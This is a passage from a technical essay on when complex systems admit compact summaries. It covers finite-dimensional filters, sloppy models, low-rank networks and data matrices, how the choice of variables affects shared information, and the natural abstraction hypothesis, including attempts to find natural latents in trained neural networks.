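where P is the variance just before the reading. With C = σ = 1, the variance settles at 0.62, and each new mean is 38% of the old mean plus 62% of the new reading. The observer can delete every reading after using it. Rounding the mean does little harm either, because each update also reduces old rounding errors to 38% of their size.

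To track several hidden quantities, the filter needs a mean for each and a covariance matrix. For an aircraft's position and velocity in three dimensions, that is 27 numbers, and only the six means depend on the readings.

### Finite filters in discrete time

If the hidden quantity never changes, filtering is ordinary estimation from independent readings, and the KPD theorem limits exact summaries to exponential families. Günther Sawitzki in 1981, and Marco Ferrante and Wolfgang Runggaldier in 1990, proved similar results for quantities that change. *Sufficient conditions for finite dimensionality of filters in discrete time* (Runggaldier and Spizzichino, 2001) summarizes these results. Under regularity assumptions, a filter with a fixed number of parameters can exist only if the readings have an exponential-family distribution given the hidden state. The beliefs then form an exponential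 family too. Ferrante adds in *A note about the filtering problem in discrete time* (1996) that, under further assumptions, the law of motion must also have exponential form.

Under these assumptions, therefore, no exact finite filter exists for an instrument with Cauchy errors, however simply the object moves. Normal errors don't guarantee that one exists, because the object's motion can change the belief between readings so that it no longer belongs to the same family of distributions.

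Runggaldier and Spizzichino look for exceptions to the idea that only normal models work. They choose a family of beliefs and then solve for laws of motion that preserve it. In one of their examples, the readings are random waiting times, the hidden quantity is the rate at which the events occur, and the beliefs are gamma distributions with two parameters. The filter is exact, but the law of motion has to change at every step on a fixed schedule. The example is an exception, but it is hard to imagine a natural system that follows such a schedule.

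### The cubic sensor

In continuous time, even a very simple system can have no finite filter. Suppose a particle moves at random along a line, and an instrument measures the cube of its position, x³, with added noise. Hazewinkel, Marcus and Sussmann (1983), in *Non existence of finite-dimensional filters for conditional statistics of the cubic sensor*, outline a proof that no finite list of numbers, updated smoothly as the signal arrives, gives the exact expected value of any function of the position, apart from constants and functions that grow extremely fast. No such list gives even the exact probability that the particle is to the right of zero.

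The proof starts from the equation for the belief p, before rescaling to make the total probability one:

dp = (½·d²/dx² − ½x⁶)·p dt + x³·p dy

Call the operator in brackets L₀ and multiplication by x³ L₁. The argument has three main steps:

1. Applying L₀ and L₁ in opposite orders gives different results. The difference, L₀L₁ − L₁L₀, is a new operator, which represents another direction in which the signal can move the belief. Combining the new operator with the old ones in the same way can give still more directions.
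2. If the instrument measured x instead of x³, this would stop after four operators: L₀, x, d/dx and the constant 1. That is the Kalman case. With x³ it never stops, and it generates every differential operator with polynomial coefficients.
3. A finite filter would have to reproduce all these combinations through movements of its own list of numbers. An algebraic theorem shows that no finite-dimensional space allows this, except in the trivial case where nothing moves. The quantity that the filter calculates must then be constant.

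The same holds for an instrument that measures x + εx³ for any nonzero ε. Hazewinkel and colleagues thought it highly likely that the algebra behaves this way for almost all systems with polynomial equations, but they had no general proof.

Václav Beneš found in 1981 that some nonlinear forces still allow an exact finite filter when the instrument measures x itself. The condition is that f′ + f² is a quadratic function of x, where f(x) is the velocity the force gives the particle. One solution is f(x) = tanh x, which pushes the particle away from zero at a speed that levels off at 1. A particle that starts at zero then moves exactly as if a coin toss had decided whether it drifts left or right at constant speed. The belief is a mixture of two bell curves, which two numbers are enough to describe. But the condition is an exact equation, and most forces don't satisfy it.

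### Approximate filters

Hazewinkel and colleagues stress that their theorem covers only exact filters. For small ε, they expect the ordinary Kalman filter to give reasonable results for x + εx³, and they cite proofs that it approximates the exact mean. As with normal readings that include a few outliers, a tiny change to the model destroys the exact summary but barely affects the approximate one.

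A larger departure from the Kalman case can make a simple approximation fail. The extended Kalman filter, a standard engineering method, replaces the instrument's curve with its tangent line at the current estimate. For the cubic sensor, that line is flat when the estimate is zero. The filter then gives every reading zero weight, so the estimate stays at zero even if the particle has wandered far away and the readings are enormous. An observer who stored a rough histogram of the belief would notice at once that the particle had moved. A good approximate summary can therefore exist even where a standard method fails to find it.

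## Physical models, networks and data tables: how much compression is measured

Theorems about idealised models can't be used to work out how often real systems have good approximate summaries, so researchers have counted how many numbers it takes to reproduce a model's predictions, a network's behaviour or a table of data. The counts are often small, but some apply only to a model's parameters, not its state, and some are small for reasons unrelated to shared structure.

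### Stiff and sloppy combinations

A model with several unknown parameters has a Fisher information matrix in place of a single Fisher information. Its entries are

gᵢⱼ = average of (∂ log p/∂θᵢ) · (∂ log p/∂θⱼ)

Each eigenvector of this matrix is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue λ measures how well the data determine that combination. After n readings, the smallest achievable standard error for the combination is about 1/√(nλ).

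Suppose a sample contains unknown amounts a and b of two radioactive isotopes that decay at almost the same rate. Half the readings, taken early, measure a + b. The other half, taken later and corrected for the decay of the first isotope, measure a + 1.01b. If every reading has an error variance of 1, the eigenvalues are about 2 and 0.000012. The large one corresponds roughly to the sum of a and b, and the small one to their difference. Learning the difference as precisely as the sum therefore takes about 160,000 times as many readings.

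Physicists call well-determined combinations stiff and poorly determined ones sloppy. A model is sloppy if its eigenvalues span many powers of ten and are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

### Diffusion and magnets from a distance

Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, studied how this pattern arises in two physical models. In the first, particles start at one site in a long row. At each step, each particle stays put or hops one to three sites left or right. The model's seven parameters are the rates of these seven moves. The rates need not add up to one, so the number of particles can change.

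After one step, the density at each site is simply one of the parameters, and all seven eigenvalues are equal. After t steps, raising the rate of hops of length μ by a small amount δ changes the density at site j by

δ · t · ρₜ₋₁(j − μ)

where ρₜ₋₁ is the density one step earlier. Each parameter therefore adds a shifted copy of the same curve. As the particles spread out, the curve becomes wide and smooth, and copies shifted by a site or two look almost identical. An observer can easily detect the total of the changes, but can hardly tell which rate changed. If all seven rates are 1/7, the largest eigenvalues behave as follows:

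| What the combination changes | Growth with time | After 1 step | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of particles | t^(3/2) | 1 | 990 |
| Drift | t^(1/2) | 1 | 5 |
| Diffusion constant | t^(−1/2) | 1 | 0.009 |
| Skew | t^(−3/2) | 1 | 0.00001 |

The first three combinations are the three terms of the diffusion equation, which physicists use for all kinds of randomly moving particles. The finer details of the hops have almost no effect on the later densities. Machta and colleagues give the example of a water molecule's bond angle, which is not needed to predict diffusion and cannot be inferred from measuring it.

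Their second model is the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of spins that each point up or down and influence nearby spins. They used 13 parameters, for an external magnetic field and the couplings between nearby spins, and a 64 × 64 grid at the critical temperature, where clusters of aligned spins occur at every size. The model is an exponential family, so 13 sums are an exact summary when every spin is visible. Machta and colleagues then hid half the sites in a checkerboard pattern, then half of the remaining sites, and so on. The two eigenvalues for the field and the distance from the critical temperature hardly shrank, while the other eleven kept falling.

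This is good evidence that distance can make most of a model's parameters irrelevant. But the two remaining numbers describe the law that the spins follow, not the state of any particular magnet. At the critical temperature, the grid has an entropy of about 1,800 bits, and knowing the exact temperature and field provides none of them.

Eigenvalues also depend on units. Switching a length parameter from metres to millimetres divides its diagonal entry in the matrix by a million, so a wide spread can partly reflect how the model is parameterized. *Information loss under coarse-graining* (2017) addresses this objection for physical models like these by showing that relevant and irrelevant directions behave differently under coarse-graining whatever the choice of parameters.

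### Sloppy models in other sciences

Machta and colleagues compared the two physical models with models of radioactive decay, a neural network and a chain of signalling reactions in a cell. In all of them, the eigenvalues fell roughly geometrically. Their chart covers ten powers of ten, so learning the sloppiest parameter combination shown would take about ten billion times as much data as learning the stiffest. The spread is far wider than random least-squares problems would produce.

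Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. According to *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (2024), models with about ten parameters commonly have a largest eigenvalue more than a million times the smallest. *Scarce Data, Noisy Inferences, and Overfitting* (2025) finds that the generalised Lotka-Volterra model, a standard description of interacting species, is intrinsically sloppy. That model has N(N + 1) parameters for N species, or 110 for ten.

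However, an evenly spaced spectrum has no natural cut-off. Suppose the data supply 10 bits about the stiffest combination of parameters, and each eigenvalue is a tenth of the one before. The data then supply 8.3, 6.7, 5.0, 3.4 and 1.7 bits about the next five combinations, and almost nothing about the rest. A hundred times as much data would constrain two more combinations. The number of parameters that matter therefore grows slowly with the amount of data, whereas in the Ising model it settles at two.

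It is also hard to say what population these models represent. Scientists wrote them to explain data they already had, and usually fitted them to the collective behaviour of many parts. Machta and colleagues note that no hierarchy should appear if each experiment measures a single parameter. *A CRISP approach to QSP* (2025), which concerns models used in drug development, similarly argues that a small model is possible because most of the detail is irrelevant to a particular question, not because biology is simple. In the hopping-particle example, an observer needs all seven rates after one step but only two or three after a hundred.

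According to the 2024 paper, it is still an open question why sloppiness is so widespread. *Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy* (2026) discusses an earlier analysis of a power generator with eleven parameters, observed from three to five seconds after a disturbance. The paper objects that the analysis's geometric method doesn't explain why the result holds, when it should fail or what it implies for other experiments. Without such an explanation, a list of sloppy models is weak evidence about systems that nobody has modelled yet.

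### How low the rank of a network is

To describe a network of N nodes, we can use a table W with N rows and N columns, in which each entry is the strength of one node's influence on another. Every such table is a sum of simple patterns:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here the u's are N-dimensional unit vectors perpendicular to each other, and so are the v's. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the strengths of the patterns. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the sum of the first n terms is the best rank-n approximation.

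Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022), in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, calculated the singular values of 679 real networks, including brains, food webs and social networks. The exact rank was often close to N. They therefore also used measures of effective rank, such as the stable rank:

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The effective rank was generally less than 10% of the number of nodes. They conclude that low effective rank may be intrinsic to many real complex systems.

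For the 502 of the 679 networks that are unweighted, the 10% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If each entry is 0 or 1 and the average node has k links, the squared singular values add up to Nk and σ₁ is at least k, so the stable rank can't exceed N/k. Any unweighted network averaging ten or more links per node therefore has a stable rank of at most 10% of N, whatever the pattern of its links.

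A random network can score even lower. Suppose someone flips a fair coin for every pair among 1,000 nodes and links the pair if the coin lands heads. The stable rank is about 2, because one pattern captures the overall density of links. But recording the network takes 499,500 bits, one for each coin flip, and no code can use fewer bits on average. A low stable rank may therefore reflect only the network's average density of links.

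Thibeault and colleagues also report six other measures of effective rank, some of which give higher values. They fitted a curve that lies above 95% of the singular values. On this curve, a singular value a tenth of the way down the list is half as large as the first, and one in the middle is a fifth as large. Most networks have singular values below this curve, but Thibeault and colleagues warn that effective ranks are often a non-negligible fraction of N. Most of the networks come from one online repository, so they are a sample of the networks that people chose to record.

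### From a network's links to its behaviour

A low-rank network matters for the question of summaries if it makes the state of the nodes easier to predict. In one class of models, which includes some recurrent neural networks, it does so exactly. Let x be the list of node states, and suppose

dx/dt = −x + s(Wx)

where s applies a fixed curve to each entry. If W has rank r, then Wx depends on x only through the r numbers Xᵢ = vᵢ·x. Multiplying the equation by each vᵢ gives r equations in which nothing but X appears, so these r numbers are enough to predict their own future. The rest of the state follows from the history of X, apart from a remnant of the starting state that dies away exponentially.

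For other models, Thibeault and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error in the rate of change caused by keeping only n such numbers. One part of the bound is proportional to the first omitted singular value, σₙ₊₁. They tested the method on a high school epidemic, a worm's neurons, human gut microbes and a trained neural network. The reduced equations reproduced features such as the onset of the epidemic and became more accurate as n increased.

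The gut microbiome was harder to compress. Thibeault and colleagues combined 76 of the new variables to approximate the total abundance of 838 kinds of microbe, and the error fell more slowly than the singular values. The reduced model was also more complicated. Microbes in the original model influence each other in pairs, but the new variables interact in groups of up to four. Written out in full, the equations for 76 variables can have more than five million coefficients, while the original network has at most about 700,000 links. The paper considered only linear summaries, meaning weighted sums of the node states. A smaller nonlinear summary might exist, but they point out that nonlinear summaries are much harder to find.

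Masuda and Eldo (2026), in *Spectral dimension reduction of dynamical systems on graphons*, extend the method to the limit of an ever-growing network. If the limit has finite rank, the reduction is exact for two classes of dynamics, and the number of variables does not depend on the number of nodes. Otherwise, the error depends on how fast the singular values fall. The theory covers dense networks, in which a typical node is linked to a fixed share of all the others. This excludes friendship networks, because the number of friends a person has does not grow in proportion to the population.

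A more basic objection is that these results assume an isolated network. Wan and Rosenbaum (2025), in *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, study networks that receive many independent inputs from outside. Suppose the strong part of a network is a single pattern, −10·uuᵀ, which pushes back whenever the nodes move together in the direction u. If the input x changes slowly, the state z settles at

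z = (1 − W)⁻¹x

The network divides any input along u, the direction that dominates the table of links, by 11 and passes on inputs perpendicular to u unchanged. With 1,000 nodes, the response varies equally in 999 directions and hardly at all along u. Wan and Rosenbaum simulated such a network with additional weak random links and found that the variance along u was more than 132 times smaller than along a random direction.

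The number of dimensions in a network's response depends on how u and v align. When Wan and Rosenbaum replaced uuᵀ with uvᵀ, where u and v are perpendicular, a single direction contained over 40% of the variance. But they prove that, near a stable equilibrium, strong low-rank networks respond in many dimensions to slow, high-dimensional input if their u's and v's overlap enough. They show that networks made of distinct groups, including a standard model of the cerebral cortex, meet this condition. So we can't infer from a low-rank table of links that a network's state has a small summary.

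### Reading a network from a few nodes

Weighted sums over all nodes are of little use to an observer who sees only part of a network. In *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes*, Masuda, Eldo and Bandara (2026) ask whether the states of a few nodes can be used to reconstruct the rest. For each combination of 14 networks and 17 kinds of dynamics, including epidemics, gene regulation and ecosystems, they varied one control parameter, such as the infection rate, over 51 values and calculated the state the network settled into at each value. They then trained a program to reconstruct the states of all N nodes from those of about ln N nodes.

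In a network of 62 dolphins, four well-chosen animals were enough to reconstruct the infection levels of all 62 with a typical error of 0.43% of the full range. Simple linear reconstruction often worked nearly as well as a neural network. By most measures, the 51 states had an effective rank of three or less.

This measurement comes closest of all these to redundancy, because a small part of the system determines a variable that matters everywhere. But the experimenters created that variable, and they varied only one control parameter, so the equilibria of a given model lie along a curve or a few branches of one. The state of even a single node can identify a point on a curve if it always rises with the parameter. The experiment would be more informative if dozens of independent influences acted on the network at once, as they do on a real population of dolphins.

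Masuda and colleagues also tested whether a program trained on one kind of dynamics works on another. A program trained on epidemics reconstructed a model of neural activity on the dolphin network with an error of 5.5%. Programs tended to transfer well among 11 of the 17 dynamics. In the other six, nodes respond to differences between their own states and their neighbours', and programs trained on one of these did not transfer well even to the other five. Every program trained on a single kind of dynamics had an error of about 28% or more on at least one other, so a mapping that works for one process on a network can fail for another process on the same network.

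### Large data tables

Data tables, such as film ratings with a row for each viewer and a column for each film, also often have low effective rank. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the eigenvalues of correlation tables for different types of real data drop sharply after the first few. For film ratings, analysts tend to explain the low rank by saying that a few genres account for people's tastes.

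Udell and Townsend (2017), in *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?*, argue that no such explanation is necessary. They assume that each viewer has a list of traits α, each film has a list of traits β, and the rating is a smooth function f(α, β). The lists may be very long. Their theorem says that a table with m rows and n columns is within a small error, in every entry, of a table whose rank grows only like log(m + n). The proof has two steps:

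1. Expand f as a power series in β. This turns each rating into the inner product of two lists, one for the viewer and one for the film, which may be enormously long.
2. Project all the lists at random into a space with far fewer dimensions. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, the inner products barely change, and the number of dimensions needed depends on how many lists there are but not on how long they are.

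Udell and Townsend call this bad news for researchers who look for meaning in low-rank structure. A related theorem of theirs applies even to the identity table, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rows have nothing in common. If we give each row a random direction in a space of many dimensions, the directions are nearly perpendicular, and their inner products approximate the table. Each row's short list of numbers is then just an arbitrary label. For a million rows and an error of 0.1, the theorem guarantees an approximation of rank about 104,000 or less.

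Budzinskiy (2024) found in *When big data actually are low-rank* that the main theorem is correct but had been wrongly described as giving a rank that doesn't depend on the number of traits. The bound contains the square of constants that exceed mᵐ, where m now stands for the number of traits. With ten traits, the constants are already above ten billion. If the number of traits stays fixed while the table grows, the power series alone gives the stronger result that the rank eventually stops growing.

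Budzinskiy proves that the rank is independent of m for three narrower classes of function: those that depend only on the inner product of α and β, those that depend only on the distance between them, and positive-definite kernels that depend only on their difference. Most smooth functions of many traits have no such guarantee, so low rank in a real table needs an explanation.

Even within these classes, the guaranteed ranks are large. For a plain inner product of very long lists and an error of 0.1, the bound improves on the trivial one only when the table has more than about 19,000 rows and columns. At 100,000 rows and columns, it guarantees a rank of at most 21,713, and storing the two sets of lists takes 43% as many numbers as storing the table. At a billion, the guaranteed rank is 38,291, which is a tiny fraction of the table's size but far more than a handful of genres.

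Udell and Townsend tested their theory on one kind of simulated table, with up to 3,000 rows. They drew the traits at random from a sphere in 1,000 dimensions and used f = exp(−|α − β|²). Budzinskiy points out that on a sphere f depends only on the inner product, so the table belongs to one of the special classes. The table is also nearly constant, because random directions in 1,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular. About 99.9% of the entries lie within 0.03 of 0.135, and 0.03 was the largest error that Udell and Townsend allowed. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about film ratings, which vary a great deal.

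A low-rank approximation summarises the table of film ratings, but its terms need not correspond to anything in the world. Two analysts with the same approximation can also use different coordinates for it, because an invertible linear transformation of the viewers' numbers can be offset by a matching transformation of the films' numbers, leaving every approximated rating unchanged. The analysts can convert between their coordinates, but nothing in the table favours either set.

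### Systems that resist compression

Udell and Townsend note that a random table almost surely has full rank, so real data sets must be far from average. A counting argument extends this to every kind of summary, linear or not. There are fewer short strings of bits than long ones, so no code can shorten more than one in a thousand strings of a given length by more than ten bits. The systems people summarise successfully are exceptions, and systems they can't summarise are easy to name.

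Temperature and pressure supply almost none of the roughly 8 × 10²³ bits needed to specify the exact state of the molecules in a litre of air. Rounding off the molecules' positions reduces the number of bits, but the shorter description doesn't stay accurate for long because collisions amplify the rounding errors.

The output of a good cipher is hard to compress for a different reason. A program can generate a billion bits from a 256-bit key, so the program and key together are a short, exact summary of the output. But nobody knows a practical way to find the key from the output, or to distinguish the output from coin flips without the key. So a short summary can exist even when no realistic observer could compute it.

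An individual's genome lies in between, because the information its cells share is highly redundant but not small. The great majority of its roughly three billion letters are the same in everyone, and someone with a reference copy can record the rest as a list of several million differences. That list fits in a few megabytes, but a handful of numbers can't replace it. Ancestry predicts some of the differences but not most of the detail. Nearly every cell in the person's body carries the same list, apart from a few mutations, so two laboratories with different blood samples from the same person will recover almost the same list.

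## Two particles in two coordinate systems: how the answer depends on the choice of variables

The two blood samples share a latent if we treat each sample as a separate variable. Chan, Lang and Jenner show with a simple example that choosing different variables can make shared information disappear.

Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero, and each side is equally likely. Given the side, each particle is equally likely to be anywhere on it within a metre of zero, independently of the other. The side is then an exact natural latent of one bit, because you can tell the side from either position, and the positions are independent given the side.

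A physicist could instead record the particles' centre of mass and their separation, x₁ − x₂, which together contain the same information as the two positions. The side can still be worked out from the centre of mass, but not from the separation, since two particles 20 centimetres apart could be on either side. The two numbers still share 0.44 bits, because the separation must be small when the centre of mass is close to zero. But no quantity except a constant can be worked out both from the centre of mass alone and from the separation alone, so there is no exact natural latent.

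Normal variables show the effect more cleanly. Two normal variables with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9 share 1.2 bits. The covariance of their sum and difference is

Cov(X₁ + X₂, X₁ − X₂) = Var(X₁) − Var(X₂) = 0

For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so the sum and difference share no information. Taking the sum and difference can also create shared information. If two independent normal variables have variances of 19 and 1, their sum and difference have a correlation of 0.9.

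We can remove the dependence between any two continuous variables by keeping X₁ and replacing X₂ with its percentile among the values it could have had given X₁. This percentile is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 whatever X₁ is, and X₁ and the percentile together still determine X₂. We can create dependence just as easily by describing two unrelated coin flips with two variables that each list both results. These variables have an exact natural latent of two bits.

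We therefore can't say how often shared latents exist until we have chosen how to divide the world into variables. Sufficient statistics don't have this problem, because the information a whole data set contains about a parameter doesn't depend on the coordinates used for the data. Wentworth and Lorell avoid the problem in their theorem by assuming that both agents have the same observables.

### Locality as a way to choose variables

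Wentworth replied that the causal structure of the universe strongly favours one way of dividing it into variables. Because influences are local, each small region of space and time should be a variable. Mixing the states of five distant regions into one variable makes little sense, and an agent's senses don't normally deliver them mixed that way. Observers can still choose how to describe the inside of each region, but that choice doesn't change what the region shares with others.

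Wentworth also suggested redrawing several variables at once when testing for redundancy, so that information shared by only two closely coupled variables doesn't count. Under this test, which side the two particles are on isn't redundant in either coordinate system. With a thousand particles on the same side, the side is redundant if we use positions, because we can still infer it from the particles we don't redraw. It isn't redundant if we use the centre of mass and the separations, because redrawing the centre of mass alone can move the whole group to the other side.

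Jenner was not convinced that locality rules out such coordinates, because physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. When two bodies attract only each other, the centre of mass moves at a constant velocity and the separation follows its own equation, so each can be predicted without the other. Coordinates that make prediction easy can therefore also remove shared information.

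Jenner also worried that many local changes can add up to a non-local one. For example, if a thousand switches in a row are always all on or all off, any one of them shows whether the row is on. We could instead describe every switch after the first by whether it matches its left neighbour. Each of these 999 new variables depends on only two neighbouring switches, but they all always have the value "match", so only the first switch's variable still shows whether the row is on.

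A stricter rule would exclude this case by requiring that each old variable also be computable from nearby new variables. Recovering the state of the last switch takes all thousand new variables, so this description fails. If the translation is local in both directions, anything that could be read from every small region can still be read from every slightly larger one. Regions that were independent given a latent also remain so if they are far enough apart. Locality therefore seems a good answer for latents shared between distant regions, but it helps less with neighbouring regions and doesn't determine how large the regions should be.

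### Redundant records in quantum physics

Physicists face a similar problem when they try to explain why the everyday world looks classical. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, and the same superposition can be written as a combination of states in infinitely many ways. Wojciech Zurek's research programme, quantum Darwinism, looks for variables that a system's surroundings record many times, so that separate observers can read them and agree.

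Suppose three particles are in an equal superposition of "all spins up" and "all spins down". If we measure one spin vertically, we can predict the vertical results for the other two. If we measure the spins sideways instead, any two results are unrelated, and we find a pattern only when we compare all three. Only the vertical variable is therefore recorded redundantly. With two particles, the sideways results would match as well, so redundancy would not distinguish the two directions.

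The result depends on treating each particle as a separate system. A reversible operation on all three at once can remove the records completely, but operations on one particle at a time can't. *Classical branch structure from spatial redundancy in a many-body wavefunction* (2016) divides space into regions and shows that redundant local records determine a unique set of "branches", components that behave like separate classical histories, if no record spans too great a distance. *Classical branches and entanglement structure in the wavefunction of cosmological fluctuations* (2017) finds such records in a simple model of a field, where short waves in many separate regions record the configuration of the long ones.

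This work shows how much a division into regions can achieve. But it assumes spatial locality from the start, so it isn't independent evidence that the division is the right one.

### Splitting doughnuts into size and flavour

After dividing the world into regions or objects, we still have to decide which of their properties to treat as variables. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work imagined taking one doughnut from each of three boxes every day. The proportion of big doughnuts is the same in all three boxes, but only the first two have the same proportion of vanilla ones.

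In a simplified version, a baker flips one coin each morning to choose the size of all the doughnuts, a second to choose the flavour for the first two boxes, and a third to choose the flavour for the last box. Take three doughnuts, one from each box. As with the headline in the three newspapers, the shared size doesn't explain the flavour that only the first two have in common, so there is no natural latent over the three doughnuts. But if we split each doughnut into a size and a flavour, the three sizes have an exact natural latent.

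The participant who proposed this split also saw a danger in it, because one can look for a convenient split in any collection of things. A good method should find the concept "tree" in a thousand trees, but nothing in a mixture of tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers. Yet everything in that mixture contains hydrogen, so if we can keep that property and set aside the others, the mixture also has a natural latent, though one that contains zero bits. The participant suggested checking how much of the objects' information the shared part accounts for. This would exclude the hydrogen, but there is no obvious threshold for how much is enough.

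A commenter on *Natural latents: the concepts* called this kind of reasoning circular. People who classify living things by their genomes, fur or bark may get the same groups each time, but they know to look at those properties only because they already understand what dogs and trees are like.

In *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (2025), Wentworth asks why a water bottle seems like a natural thing while its left half does not. He considers three possible grounds for preferring some concepts over others: that other minds can translate them, that the environment preserves the information in them, and that training tends to produce them. Ideally, researchers would show that all three lead to the same concepts. A commenter objected that even once a model of the world is settled, how to divide it up is a further choice.

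### Senses, goals and limits

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood argues that minds share abstractions almost entirely because the minds are similar. If two systems are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera, perhaps only the first will form the concept "blue". A mind's limits matter too, since a tarantula could watch lectures on Bulgarian history and still not form the concept of Bulgaria.

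To isolate the effect of goals, Harwood describes a game on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels, in which a player moves a cursor and flips pixels. System A scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. System B scores points for white pixels on the outer rim and black ones in the middle. If both have to use short programs, Harwood expects A to develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B to develop "rim" and "middle". With more memory, either could instead store separate instructions for each pixel. Harwood concludes that the natural abstraction hypothesis requires so many similarities in senses, environments, limits and goals that it is close to the claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

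However, the game is a weak test because it starts from a random board. If the pixels are independent, they share no information. Suppose instead that someone finds a finished board and doesn't know which system played. The finder can identify the player from either half of the board, and the player's identity explains everything the halves have in common. It is therefore an exact natural latent, whatever the finder's goals. A commenter made the related point that if A and B play on the same board, each has to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves.

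Wentworth agrees that minds need mostly the same environment to converge, but he doesn't think they need similar senses or goals. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, but they developed concepts of both as their capabilities grew. He expects each environment to have a discrete set of natural abstractions, with weaker minds using different subsets of it. He thinks one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to find that minds with different goals don't converge, provided that the goals reward general-purpose capabilities and the minds achieve them. This condition makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a defender can always say that a mind that didn't converge wasn't capable enough.

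In *The conversation* (2024), Martín Soto questioned Wentworth about the standard example of a gas. Soto argued that pressure is useful to people who care about large-scale behaviour, but not to someone who cares about the position of one molecule. Wentworth answered that such a person has nothing better to use, because chaos soon erases any other information from their imprecise measurements. He agreed, though, that the best summary depends on what an observer's senses can distinguish.

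For a gas, sharper senses make little difference. In ordinary air, each molecule collides several billion times a second, and each collision multiplies an error in its position by a few hundred. Thirty extra decimal places of precision would let an observer follow the molecules for only about two nanoseconds longer. Differences between observers matter more in systems that preserve detail, such as a hard disk.

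Wentworth also argued that learning many abstractions is useful for some goals. If players find out how to win a game only when it is nearly over, they benefit from gathering information and resources that would help with many possible goals. Soto found this reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments.

A commenter thought that Soto had given the world itself too small a role. The "center point of America", an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is a well-defined summary of where people live, but unlike pressure, it has little effect on anything else. Soto replied that this only moves the problem, because for any quantity one can define just as many others that it affects. That is true if every definable quantity counts equally, but it is less troubling if only a few of them last long enough for any observer to use.

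Stakenborg (2026), in *An ontology of representations*, argues that even the summary of a gas depends on human choices. To define the gas's entropy, physicists divide its possible states into cells, and classical mechanics doesn't determine which cells to use. Temperature has no single microscopic definition either, since it corresponds to different things in a gas of molecules and in radiation. Stakenborg adds that every measurement is a physical interaction at a particular scale, made with instruments that people designed around their own senses and theories.

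The first two points seem weaker than the third. Halving the cell width along every position and momentum coordinate adds six bits per molecule to the entropy of every state, so the differences between states don't change. In a hot oven, the air, the walls and the radiation are very different microscopically, but you can measure the same temperature from any of them, which is the redundancy that a natural latent needs. The third point, scale, is a real difficulty because observers who interact with the world at very different scales may have few variables in common.

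A reader of Stakenborg's essay thought both sides were partly wrong. This reader had trained the same kind of network on different amounts of text. The network learned nothing that transferred to new material when it could memorise the text, but it learned concepts that did transfer when there was too much to memorise. Limited memory may therefore help learners find general structure, though the experiment doesn't show that different learners would find the same structure.

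### Shared information that nobody can compute

In his exchange with Harwood, Wentworth argues that a mind that reasons correctly with little computation reasons through natural abstractions. He says a mind could do without them, for example by simulating everything at the quantum level, but that this would take exponentially more computation. His argument depends on how much computation reasoning takes, whereas the theorems about natural latents are only about information.

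Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate the difference with a one-way permutation, a function that scrambles data without losing any of it and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose X is a random string of 256 bits. Alice sees f(X) and Bob sees g(X), where f and g are unrelated one-way permutations. Each observation determines X, and X determines both observations, so X is an exact natural latent. But neither Alice nor Bob can find X, and the two observations look to them like unrelated noise. Finding X by testing a billion billion candidates a second would take more than 10⁵¹ years on average.

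Limited computation can also make a latent work better in practice than in theory. Another reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work pointed out that two regions of a gas may not be independent given its temperature and pressure. If one end of the room used to be warmer, deterministic laws preserve traces of that history in the exact state of the molecules. Only an observer with perfect measurements and unlimited computing power could find the resulting correlations, so for real observers the temperature and pressure explain everything the regions share.

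Chan, Lang and Jenner mention a version of information theory that accounts for computational limits. Some results about natural abstractions may carry over to it, but others would need new proofs. The Telephone theorem, for example, relies on information about the original message never increasing along the chain, whereas usable information can increase. If one player has enough computing power to break a code and passes on the plain text, the next player learns something that the earlier ones couldn't work out.

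## Trained neural networks: whether separate learners share latents

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, neural networks trained separately on data from the same world should learn many of the same latents. Networks are easier to test than people or animals, because researchers can choose what a network learns from, train it twice and read every number it computes. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth describes a "mind-first" route, which is to train networks of several designs on several sets of real-world data and look for things they all represent. He considers this route wide open, but most of his work in the past few years has started from physical systems such as gases.

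### Attempts to compute natural latents

Wentworth's experiments on networks have had limited success. In the comments on *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), he explains that his early calculation of local abstractions in an image generator, which went quite well, used a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In late 2023 and early 2024, he and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that changes natural latents inside a standard image generator, so that a user could, for example, move one person's head. It didn't work very well, and they learned little from the failure. Wentworth thought the results were about as good as those on the digits, but there he had only hoped to move anything at all in a natural way. He and Lorell had deliberately taken the quickest and crudest option at every step, so the failure is weak evidence against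 the theory. Several weeks of applying natural latents to fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

Kleinman and colleagues' network provides a more complete test. It found most of the 8.9 bits they had built into pairs of computer-generated images. The network has two encoders, one for each image in a pair. Each encoder produces a common code and a private code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the two codes. Training penalises any difference between the two common codes, which is a form of the redundancy condition. It also penalises a bit in a private code 100 times as much as a bit in the common code, so the network puts whatever it can into the common code.

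Kleinman and colleagues also tried real handwriting. Each pair consisted of two examples of the same digit, rotated by independent random angles. The common code appeared to capture which digit it was, while the private codes captured the rotation and the thickness of the strokes. But the researchers used human labels to pair the images, so the test doesn't show that a network would pick out the ten digits from unlabelled handwriting.

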